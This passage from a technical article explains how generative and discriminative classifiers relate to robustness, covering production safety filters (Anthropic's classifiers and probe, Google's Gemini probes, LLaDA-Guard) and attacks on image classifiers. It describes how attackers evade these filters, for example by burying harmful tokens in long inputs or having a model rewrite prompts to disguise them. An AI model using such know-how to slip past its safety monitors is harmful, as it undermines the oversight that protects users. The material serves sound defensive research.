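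Masking preserves the role of denoising. For images, Tweedie's formula turns the average clean image into a score. For text, the denoiser's output is a list of probabilities for each hidden token, and these give the Concrete score directly. If two texts differ only at position i, then:

p(x′) / p(x) = p(new token | rest of the text) / p(old token | rest of the text)

If a network fills the gap in "the cat sat on the …" with "mat" at a probability of 0.3 and "moon" at 0.003, the sentence ending in "mat" is 100 times as probable as the one ending in "moon". The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) covers two derivations of this link between token probabilities and the ratios of sentence probabilities, which show that a network can learn the ratios through ordinary cross-entropy training on tokens. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of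 the Data Distribution* (2023) instead trains a network to output the ratios directly, with a loss that takes into account that they must be positive.

Yusuf and colleagues use masking to steer a text generator away from unsafe content. Their method adapts a formula from image generation:

safe prediction = overall prediction + odds × (overall prediction − unsafe prediction)

Here the odds are the probability that the masked text comes from an unsafe original, divided by the probability that it comes from a safe one. If the probability of an unsafe original is 0.2, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With those odds, a word that fills a gap 30% of the time overall and 80% of the time in unsafe texts fills it 0.30 + 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.80) = 17.5% of the time in safe texts.

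An ideal classifier trained on masked texts would supply exactly these odds. Instead of training one, Yusuf's team estimates the unsafe prediction from known unsafe texts (500 to 1,000 were enough) and replaces the odds with an adjustable approximation. Their method generates text rather than labeling it, but the same comparison between label-specific predictions can also be used to filter text, as Lek and colleagues do with their guard model, described below.

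### A linear probe contains one direction

The simplest probe shows how little generative knowledge a good classifier may need. Suppose the activations for harmless and harmful inputs follow two bell curves with means m₀ and m₁ and the same covariance matrix S, which describes how the activations vary together. The two scores at an activation vector x are:

score of harmful inputs = S⁻¹(m₁ − x)

score of harmless inputs = S⁻¹(m₀ − x)

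The gradient of the log-odds is the difference between the gradients of the two classes' log-densities, S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀). Because x cancels, the gradient is the same vector everywhere, and the ideal classifier is a linear probe with that vector as its weights. This formula gives the slopes of 2.67 and −1.33 in the earlier example with two correlated numbers.

A probe that reads 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights and a constant, while describing the two bell curves takes about 8.4 million numbers. Many different pairs of curves therefore give the same probe. For instance, shifting both means together at right angles to the weights doesn't change the probe, and there are 4,095 independent directions for such a shift. Following the gradient moves the activations in a straight line forever, with the output rising towards 1, and doesn't lead to a typical harmful activation.

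Someone who also has plenty of harmless text can recover much more. They can run the language model on that text to estimate m₀ and S, multiply the probe's weights by S to recover m₁ − m₀, and add m₀ to get m₁. In this idealized case, m₁ and S completely describe the harmful activations, but the probe contributed only one direction, and the rest came from harmless text. Real harmful and harmless activations presumably also differ in how they vary. If so, the ideal gradient changes from one activation to another, and a linear probe can't represent it.

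Training with noise of variance v changes the probe's direction by replacing the covariance matrix S with S + vI, where I is the identity matrix. This reduces the weights most where the activations vary least. Suppose two independent activations separate the labels equally well. The first has means 2 apart and a variance of 1, and the second has means 0.2 apart and a variance of 0.01. Without noise, their ideal weights are 2 and 20, so a tiny change to the second activation has a large effect. With noise of variance 0.25, the weights become 1.6 and 0.77. This makes the probe much less sensitive to small changes, but it contains no more information about what harmful inputs look like.

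A full guard model is very different because it usually starts as a language model with billions of parameters, which learned to predict text before it was trained to label it. Its gradient with respect to the token vectors varies with the text, and it contains a great deal of generative knowledge whether or not its developers made it robust. An engineer with a language model's weights can also trace a probe's gradient back through the model to the token vectors. That gradient also varies with the text, but the additional information in it comes from the language model.

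### Anthropic's classifiers

The papers that describe the main production systems mention neither noise on vectors nor gradient-based adversarial training. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built both by fine-tuning language models on synthetic data. To make the data, they wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and restricted content, and had a language model without safety training generate prompts and answers that covered the rules.

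The team then varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known attack techniques. They also used a language model to generate new attacks for the training data. This resembles adversarial training because the classifier is trained on attacks with their correct labels, but Sharma's team doesn't describe searching for the small change that most increases the current classifier's error. They withheld some details for security reasons, so the published account may be incomplete.

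Translation and paraphrase act as a kind of noise because they change the text at random while keeping its label. The ideal classifier then learns ratios for the distribution of altered texts. But nobody has a formula for the probability that one sentence becomes another under paraphrase, so there is no equivalent of Tweedie's formula to connect those ratios to denoising. In tests with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, more variations generally improved detection. On a set of attack attempts using techniques absent from the classifiers' training, the model refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

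The answer classifier has an explicitly generative part. It gives a harm probability after every token, and its training loss is:

loss = λ × next-token loss + sum of the cross-entropy losses for harm at every token

The combined loss resembles the JEM objective of Grathwohl and colleagues, because the next-token loss rewards a high p(x) and the cross-entropy rewards a high p(y|x). In JEM, however, the same logits determine both quantities, while here a separate final layer produces the harm probability and the two tasks share only the layers below it. The next-token loss therefore doesn't force the harm output to have any particular gradient. Sharma's team includes it as regularization, to help prevent overfitting.

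In the 2026 version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every exchange. If its output exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single exchange classifier on all the traffic.

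The probe reads all of the model's layers. Cunningham's team estimates computing costs for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on that model has 188,416 weights, but they define only one direction. The probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, although it was trained on only about a quarter of the exchange data. A single direction in a good language model's activations can evidently be a strong filter. The errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

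During training, Cunningham's team averages the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens so that one unusual token can't trigger an alarm. The team calls this "smoothing", but it has little to do with randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. Averaging over tokens provides no guarantee against small changes and creates no link to a score.

Their loss also means that the probe's output doesn't estimate the posterior. Each exchange has a single label, but the probe has to produce an output while the model is still writing. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful. With ordinary cross-entropy, the best output for the shared beginning is 0.5, the true frequency of harm among exchanges that begin this way. The team wants a low output there, so they weight each token's loss by the exponential of its logit,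 divided by the sum of these exponentials over the exchange. Logits of −4, −4 and 3 get weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. A low output at the beginning then adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange turns out to be harmful. This makes sense for a filter, but it means the identity doesn't describe the probe's gradient even in the ideal case.

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack the system, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The team defines a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the rate found for the preceding two-stage system, which had no probe, the same number of attempts would yield 1.7 on average. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, so the test doesn't establish that adding the probe made the system harder to fool. It does suggest that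 the new system, which uses much less compute, is not much worse.

### Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They minimized ordinary cross-entropy on clean activations from a single layer. According to the paper's list of datasets, they used the known jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks only for testing, so the probes had neither noise training nor adversarial training. They trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe that did best on separate validation data.

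Their results illustrate a kind of failure that robustness to small changes wouldn't fix. A linear probe that averages its logits over all tokens missed 99.13% of attacks placed in very long inputs, presumably because the other tokens diluted the harmful ones. For example, if 20 harmful tokens have logits of 10 and the other 899,980 tokens have logits of −1, the average is −0.9998. The harmful tokens are easy to detect, and no activation has changed slightly in a misleading direction, but there are too few harmful tokens to raise the average much.

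Taking the highest running average instead of the overall average reduced the missed share to 1.73%, but this linear probe wrongly flagged 13.55% of long harmless inputs. The team's chosen design for further experiments passes each activation vector through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless inputs. This probe is not linear, so its gradient depends on the input. However, each part of the probe that takes a maximum has a gradient only for the tokens in its highest-scoring window, so anyone trying to use the gradient to infer what harmful text looks like would learn about a few tokens at a time.

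The selected probe still missed 42.46% of prompts that another language model had rewritten to disguise an attack. Kramár's team says its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These experiments informed the probes Google deployed, though the deployed versions may differ in design and training.

The identity for noise-trained classifiers therefore does not directly describe any of these production systems. To the extent that one of them estimates a posterior, Bayes' rule still lets us interpret its outputs as ratios. But no published evidence shows that their gradients have the properties that Srinivas and colleagues found in robust image classifiers, and it would be a mistake to infer those properties from a system's success against human attackers.

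### A guard model that reconstructs the text

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model that Lek and colleagues built, makes the generative comparison explicit. It starts from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a language model that fills in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. To judge a text, it hides some of the tokens, predicts them once under each label, and compares the log-probabilities of the real tokens:

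s = log p(judged text | context, unsafe) − log p(judged text | context, safe)

The guard outputs the sigmoid of s. When it classifies a prompt, the label is the only context. When it classifies an answer, the prompt stays visible and only answer tokens are hidden, so the prompt affects the result only by helping to predict the answer.

The model can't compute these log-probabilities exactly. It estimates each one as follows:

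1. It hides a random 15% of the judged tokens.
2. It adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens under the assumed label.
3. It multiplies the sum by the number of judged tokens divided by the number of hidden ones.
4. It repeats this with three random selections and averages the results.

For a 40-token prompt, the classifier hides six tokens. If their log-probabilities add up to −18.0 under "unsafe" and −19.2 under "safe", scaling by 40 / 6 gives −120 and −128. The difference of 8 corresponds to a harm probability of 0.9997. Two other selections of hidden tokens might give differences of −2 and 1, which would bring the average to 2.3 and the harm probability to 0.91. The choice of hidden tokens can therefore change the result substantially. In the team's tests, repeating the calculation with different selections mainly improved calibration. In theory, averaging over all masking rates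 gives a lower bound on each log-probability. A single rate gives only an approximation of that bound, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference.

The training loss combines this comparison with the term that keeps the text probable under the correct label:

loss = cross-entropy of sigmoid(s) − λ × log p(judged text | context, correct label)

Lek's team trained on 40,000 examples from two public safety datasets. Half of the examples were safe and half unsafe, and half were prompts with answers and half prompts alone. Training took under seven hours on a single graphics processor.

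LLaDA-Guard contains an estimate of the Concrete score for each label, while ordinary classifiers contain only the comparison between labels. The team demonstrated the difference by having the model rewrite unsafe prompts. The model hid the tokens that contributed most to s and filled the gaps as if the prompt were safe, repeating this until another guard model accepted the result or it reached a limit on edits. This worked for 99% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of simple test prompts, but for only 17% in a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The safe version can be a different question from the original. In the paper's example, a request about causing the end of the world becomes one about understanding the universe.

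The table compares LLaDA-Guard with other text guard models, which all predict a verdict directly. F1, measured at a threshold of 0.5, combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. AUPRC combines the same two shares over all thresholds, so it measures how well a guard ranks texts from safe to unsafe. The calibration error is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. For the last column, the team attached each of 250 safe answers first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and measured how much more often the guard called the answer unsafe when the prompt was unsafe.

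| Guard model | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | Calibration error | Increase in "unsafe" verdicts caused by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.91 | 92.66 | 0.0875 | 6.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.83 | 92.73 | 0.1091 | 30.8% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.23 | 90.58 | 0.1263 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 94.06 | 0.1384 | 42.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.05 | 87.34 | 0.0951 | 20.8% |

LLaDA-Guard's lead of 0.08 points in F1 over WildGuard is too small to matter, and each did better on three of the six datasets. Qwen3Guard ranked texts best, so its lower F1 is probably due partly to the fixed threshold, which an operator could change. LLaDA-Guard's advantage in calibration is better supported, as it had the lowest average calibration error of all 13 models tested. It was also less affected by where the harmful part of a long prompt appeared.

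For answers, LLaDA-Guard's 6% is far below WildGuard's 30.8% but above NemoGuard's 0.4% and ShieldGemma's 0%. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate instructions for judging prompts and judging answers, so developers who only want to stop the prompt from influencing the verdict on an answer have a simpler remedy than generative scoring.

An experiment in the paper's appendix used the same trained weights in two ways. In the direct version, the model read the text and predicted a hidden verdict token, as an ordinary guard does. In the other, the verdict came from comparing reconstructions, which raised the average AUPRC over five datasets from 88.9 to 91.6 and the average F1 from 79.2 to 83.3. (The paper gives an average F1 of 86.0, which doesn't match the rows it reports.) The gains in F1 ranged from 0.2 points on XSTest to 8.8 on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts with answers.

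This shows that reconstruction is the better way to use these weights. But the training loss scored the reconstructed text and not the verdict token, so the direct version was at a disadvantage. A fair test of the generative approach would require training a second copy of LLaDA to predict verdicts from the same 40,000 examples, which Lek's team doesn't report doing.

The paper and its appendix don't test LLaDA-Guard against attackers who adapt to it, and the authors warn against reading their results as a guarantee of robustness to adaptive jailbreaks. Researchers have run such tests on generative image classifiers, but those classifiers take continuous inputs and the attacks are different. LLaDA-Guard also takes more compute than a direct verdict. Scoring three selections under two labels requires six passes through the model, while a direct verdict typically requires one.

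### Shortcuts

Lek and colleagues expect generative scoring to help because it prevents a guard from relying on a few suspicious words. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) make this argument in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Suppose most toxic comments in a training set mention a certain group of people and most harmless ones don't. A discriminative classifier can label most comments correctly from the mention alone. Its loss on those comments then falls close to zero, so it learns little more from them about what makes a comment toxic. It can memorize the few exceptions. A generative classifier has to predict every word of every comment, so it can keep learning from comments it already labels correctly.

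Li's team tested this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained a small language model with the label placed before the text. To classify a comment, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label that made the comment more probable. They also trained the same architecture in two other ways. The table gives the percentage of comments classified correctly, overall and in the group of comments on which each classifier did worst.

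| What the model learned | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label given the text, p(y\|x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| The text and the label given the text, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| The text given the label, p(x\|y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did much better on the worst group but made more than twice as many errors overall. A separate discriminative model with a different architecture reached 53.3% on the worst group and 90.6% overall, so the gap also depends on which discriminative model is used for comparison. An operator would have to decide whether fairer treatment of one group is worth the additional errors. On four image datasets, the generative approach also did best on the hardest groups or in new settings, and it had higher ordinary accuracy on three of them.

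The model in the middle row learned to predict the text as well as the label, but it relied on shortcuts just as much as the purely discriminative one. Anthropic's answer classifier combines similar losses, so its next-token loss probably doesn't protect it from shortcuts either, although nobody has published that test. Apparently, generative knowledge protects a classifier from shortcuts only if the classifier's decision depends on that knowledge.

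The team also measured how strongly each comment affected the model's weights during training. For the discriminative model, this effect soon vanished for the majority of comments and later faded for the minority. For the generative model, the effect was similar for both groups and grew slightly, as expected from the argument.

A linear example in the same paper distinguishes avoiding shortcuts from having generative knowledge. Each input has one reliable feature, one shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, with linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the means and covariance of the two classes to compute the weights S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀). With only 16 training examples, linear discriminant analysis gave the shortcut almost no weight, while logistic regression relied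 on it until it was trained on thousands.

Discriminant analysis and logistic regression both produce a probe with a single direction, so the finished classifiers contain equally little information about what their classes look like. The methods differ only in how they find that direction. A developer could fit an activation probe by discriminant analysis without making it slower to run, but these papers do not test whether this would reduce a real safety probe's reliance on shortcuts. It would not always help. When Li's team made the reliable feature noisier by increasing its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs where the shortcut was misleading.

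## Whether score-like gradients make a filter harder to fool

There is a short argument that a filter with score-like gradients should be hard to fool:

1. The filter's output changes only when the input changes in a way that matters to the data, as when a gun in a photograph becomes a hair dryer.
2. Changes that matter to the data are changes in meaning.
3. A harmful input whose meaning has changed enough to pass the filter is no longer harmful.

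An attacker could then get past the filter only by giving up the harmful content. Each premise has exceptions, however.

A small change to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's output even when the gradient looks sensible. Suppose the log-odds of harm for an image are 2 and fall by 10 per unit of distance along the gradient. A change of 0.2 then brings them to zero, even if the gradient looks exactly like a real object. If they fell by only 1 per unit, the attacker would need a change of 2. The gradient also gives the slope at only one point, and the output may drop sharply a short distance away. The off-manifold robustness that Srinivas and colleagues measured reduces the effect of some meaningless changes but doesn't remove it.

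Features that predict the label in the training data may not be ones a person would consider relevant. In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, the ideal classifier's gradient is exactly the true difference between the class scores, yet tiny shifts in the many weak features fool it almost every time. A safety filter could have the same problem. If nearly all the violent images in its training data were photographs, and watercolours were rarely violent, the ideal filter would give a lower output to a watercolour of a violent scene than to a photograph of it.

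Content can also change in meaning and still be harmful. For example, an image can change from showing a kind of violence that was in the filter's training data to showing a kind that wasn't.

Score-like gradients therefore can't guarantee robustness, but they might still help. Researchers have looked for a benefit by proving results about small changes and by attacking real classifiers.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

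Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, offers a proof. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that no change shorter than the following radius can alter the majority:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

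Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof finds the worst classifier that is consistent with the vote. Suppose a filter flags 90% of the noisy copies of an image. Of all such filters, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, 1.28 standard deviations (0.64) from the image. Moving the image 0.3 towards that boundary lowers the flagged share to 75%. Moving it 0.64 lowers the share to 50%, and moving it any further flips the majority. Any other filter that starts at 90% still flags at least as large a share at every distance.

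The formula depends only on the noise level and the two probabilities, so it holds for any base classifier, even one with meaningless gradients. A certificate therefore isn't evidence that score-like gradients provide any protection. Noise training usually helps by raising pA.

The guaranteed distances are small. A change of length 0.64 could alter 1,000 pixels by about 5 brightness steps each. The same change spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image is less than half a step per colour value. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave correct, guaranteed answers for 49% of images. The best for a radius of 3 did so for 12%, and the heavier noise lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. A larger radius also risks excessive invariance, which means ignoring changes that matter.

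The operator has to estimate pA by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which limits the certified radius at σ = 0.5 to about 1.23. The certificate also applies to mistakes. If a filter passes 90% of the noisy copies of a violent image, it provably passes every image within 0.64 of it.

### Distance and meaning

Ideally, a guarantee would cover every change that leaves a person's judgement of the input the same. Ganz and colleagues point out that nobody can define this set rigorously, so researchers use a ball around the input instead. Without further assumptions, the certificate can't cover more than that ball, because any larger change would fool some base classifier with the same vote. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to regions of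 other shapes, but those regions still contain only nearby points.

A classifier that is robust to one kind of small change may not be robust to another. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of up to 8 brightness steps per colour value. It classified 70.9% of images correctly under attacks of that kind but only 2.9% when the attack slightly warped the image instead, though a person would barely notice either change.

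For text, the gap between distance and meaning is presumably wider. Suppose somebody smooths a guard model by adding noise to its token vectors and certifies a radius of 0.64. If every other token lies further away than that, the guarantee covers only the original text. A larger radius might cover replacing a word with a close synonym, but usually not a paraphrase, which changes many tokens at once, or a translation, which changes nearly all of them. For a probe, the radius would measure distance between activations, and someone would still have to show that rewording a request can't move the activations further than that. The certificate doesn't apply to a new kind of harm, because it isn't a small change to any input that the filter already flags.

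### Training for aligned gradients

Robust training tends to produce perceptually aligned gradients. Ganz's team tested whether aligned gradients also produce robustness by training classifiers to have them, without using any altered images, and then attacking the classifiers.

Their training loss adds a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy. For each training image and each class, the penalty grows with the angle between the gradient of the class's logit and a target direction. It doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so it doesn't directly flatten the output. For the most principled target, which comes from Bayes' rule, the team took a diffusion model's score for the class at a medium noise level and subtracted the model's score for all images. They also tried cruder targets, such as the direction from the training image to the average image of the class, or to one arbitrary image of it.

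The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. The attacks are from AutoAttack, a standard suite.

| Training | No attack | Straight-line distance up to 0.5 | Up to 8 steps per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients towards one arbitrary image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
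| Gradients matched to score differences | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial training, distance limit | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial training, limit per colour value | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Training for aligned gradients made the network harder to fool, and stronger penalties improved both alignment and robustness. At a distance of 1.0, twice the usual limit, the network trained on score differences reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 25.3% for the two adversarially trained networks. Adding the penalty to adversarial training with the distance limit raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% under that limit and from 19.6% to 23.5% under the other limit.

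However, the crude targets account for most of the gain. If a logit's gradient always points towards one fixed image, the logit depends only on the distance to that image. A network that fully met this target would classify each input by its distances to ten fixed images, which tiny changes to the input hardly affect. It would be fairly robust while containing almost no information about what else its classes look like. Replacing the arbitrary image with score differences added about 9 percentage points under one distance limit and 10 under the other. That increase is a better estimate of what score-like gradients contribute than the full rise from zero.

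Part of the benefit may come from regularization, meaning the penalty discourages overfitting. Ganz and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs a lot of data, and found that matching score differences raised even its ordinary accuracy, from 80.5% to 85.8%. They give regularization as the likely reason.

### Aligned gradients without robustness

"Ensemble everything everywhere", Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence for image classifiers, seemed to confirm that aligned gradients are a sign of robustness. It gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and attaches a small classifier to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these classifiers' logits by subtracting each layer's largest logit, then each class's largest remaining value across layers, and using the third-highest result for each class. Starting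 from a blank image and following the gradient for "cat" produced catlike features. The reported accuracy under attack was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, with no adversarial training.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence with the published code and attacked it more carefully. The 72% figure came from larger models that were not public. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps. The lower rows add improvements to the attack one at a time.

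| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Simple gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed with plain averaging in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients also averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The early tests overstated robustness because of gradient masking, where the gradient at an image doesn't point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The defence's randomness made the loss surface spiky, so attacks that followed the gradient kept getting stuck. CrossMax made this worse. Attacks computed on a version without CrossMax worked better against the full defence than attacks computed on the full defence itself.

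A simple check would have shown that the attack used in the original evaluation was too weak. Zhang's team replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find all of these examples, but the original one found only 60%.

The first version of the re-evaluation mistakenly allowed changes ten times as large as the limit. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The team now recommends saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

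The catlike features did show that the output rises in the direction of cats over long distances. But robustness within 8 brightness steps depends on how the output behaves over very short distances, which such pictures don't show. Some successful attacks even made recognizable changes, such as adding doglike features that changed the label from "cat" to "dog". In those cases, the classifier was apparently responding to meaningful features, but far too strongly. Zhang and colleagues note that an older defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and little robustness.

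### Generative classifiers under attack

A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so an attacker should find it hard to make an image of a cat look probable as a dog. Li and colleagues tested this in 2019 with classifiers based on variational autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and reconstruct the image from that code. Their purely generative versions were less than 50% accurate on full CIFAR-10, so the main tests used handwritten digits and a two-class dataset of airplanes and frogs.

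Most of the generative classifiers withstood attacks better than the discriminative ones. When attackers could change each colour value of the airplane and frog images by about 13 steps, four generative designs still classified between 67% and 84% correctly. Li and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause attacks to fail. If that were happening, an attack that estimates its own direction from the classifier's outputs should do better than one that uses the exact gradient. The estimating attack did much worse, leaving 95% to 96% correct. This suggests that the robustness was real against the attacks of the time, though the team does not claim that it extends to all attacks. Their detector for improbable images was less successful because it missed changes of about 26 steps, which a person could see.

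*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proves that even a nearly perfect generative classifier isn't guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs. The counterexample relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.1 has about 10^41 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so nearly all of its volume is in the thin outer shell.

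Suppose labels A and B are equally common. Almost all A inputs lie in that shell and one in a million lies in the inner ball, while almost all B inputs lie far away and one in 10^12 lies in the inner ball. An input in the inner ball is then a million times as likely to be A as B. A model that is exact for B but spreads A evenly over the whole larger ball is wrong about only one A input in a million, so it almost matches the data by the usual measures. But it gives the inner ball just 1/10^41 of A's probability, far less than the 1/10^12 it gives to B, so it labels everything there B with near certainty. An attacker can move almost any A input into the inner ball by changing it by at most 0.1. The model then rates the altered input as more probable than the original, so a filter that rejects improbable inputs would let it through.

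The proof shows that such a failure is possible, and experiments by Fetaya's team suggest that it is common on natural images. They trained flow models, which compute exact probabilities, and combined the classifier with a detector for improbable inputs. An attack that uses no gradients never fooled both the classifier and the detector on handwritten digits, but it always did on CIFAR-10, even though the allowed change to each image was less than a tenth as large. A gradient attack adapted to the detector succeeded on only 3% to 6% of the CIFAR-10 images, so someone who tried only that attack would have concluded that the system was robust.

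Two properties help explain the failure. The models give a blend of two CIFAR-10 photographs a higher probability than either original, so an attacker can move from one class to another without passing through low-probability images. Blends of digits do have low probability. The label also has little effect on the total log-probability. A difference of about 14 in log-probability is enough for a ten-class classifier to assign 99.999% probability to its answer, but the log-probability of a whole image is in the thousands and varies widely between images. Pairing an image with the wrong label therefore doesn't make it noticeably improbable.

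Although the counterexample depends on the geometry of the data, image data seem to leave much room for more robust classifiers. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) calculated how robust any classifier could be if a good image generator accurately described the data. The limit was far above what the best classifiers of the time achieved.

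Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) tested most directly whether scores make a classifier robust. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, they trained a network to estimate the score of each class at every noise level, then used these estimates to compute an image's probability under each label. The classifier got 95.04% of CIFAR-10 images right, nearly as many as a comparable discriminative network, and correctly gave blended photographs a low probability. Yet a standard gradient attack fooled it on all 216 images tested, under both of the usual limits on how much an image can be changed, so learning good scores is not enough to make a classifier robust. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that straight-line distance is a poor measure of similarity for photographs, or that a robust generative classifier needs to compress its input.

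*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) reports that an adversarially trained generative classifier matched an adversarially trained discriminative one when attacks stayed within the limit used in training, and did much better when they exceeded it.

### Diffusion classifiers

Chen and colleagues built a more robust classifier from a diffusion model. Their diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, has the model predict that noise under each label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error over all noise levels. It uses these errors in place of the log-probabilities that Zimmermann's team computed directly.

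Chen's team also adds an optional first step that changes each colour value in the image by up to 8 brightness steps to make the image more probable overall, which can undo part of an attack. The table shows their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images, in per cent. DiffPure is an older defence that cleans an image with a diffusion model before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

| Classifier | No attack | Up to 8 steps per colour value | Distance up to 0.5 | Warping |
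|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JEM | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 | 0.1 |
| DiffPure | 91.0 | 44.5 | 72.7 | 12.9 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| Diffusion classifier with first step | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |
| Adversarial training, limit per colour value | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |

Earlier tests put DiffPure at 71.3%, but Chen's team got 44.5% by computing exact gradients and averaging them over the defence's randomness. They examined their own classifier in a similar way. Its gradients varied little between runs, and an attack designed to make the first step ineffective did no better than the main attack. Exact gradients needed so much memory that the team could use them only with a shortened first step. In that setting, exact gradients gave 69.5%, close to the 69.9% from the approximation used for the main results.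 This makes gradient masking less likely, but the 75.7% was measured only with the approximation.

The results for warping call for more caution. The warping attack did not lower the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy, although the same classifier lost more than half of its correct answers when colour values were changed. The classifier may really be robust to warping, or the attack may be unsuited to it.

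Chen and colleagues find that, in theory, an optimal diffusion classifier would be right 100% of the time under attack. But "optimal" here means that the diffusion model fits the labelled test images perfectly. An altered image of a cat is still closest to its own original, which is already labelled as a cat in the data the model fits. The result doesn't apply to a model that has to classify new images.

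The follow-up paper *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs instead of attacks. It shows that a diffusion classifier's output can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, because the classifier averages over Gaussian noise. The resulting guarantee is weak, with an average radius of only 0.156. The paper then adapts the classifier to noisy images and applies randomized smoothing, which guarantees correct answers for 82.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, no future attack within those distances can lower these figures. However, each image took about a billion runs of the network.

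The proof also suggests why the diffusion classifier does better than Zimmermann's score-based classifier. Both use networks trained to denoise images, so both encode similar information about what the classes look like. The diffusion classifier averages its errors over random noise, which limits how fast its output can change as the input changes, while the score-based classifier follows a single path for each label without averaging. The two systems differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the robustness comes more from the averaging than from the learned scores.

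### Robust accuracy in 2026

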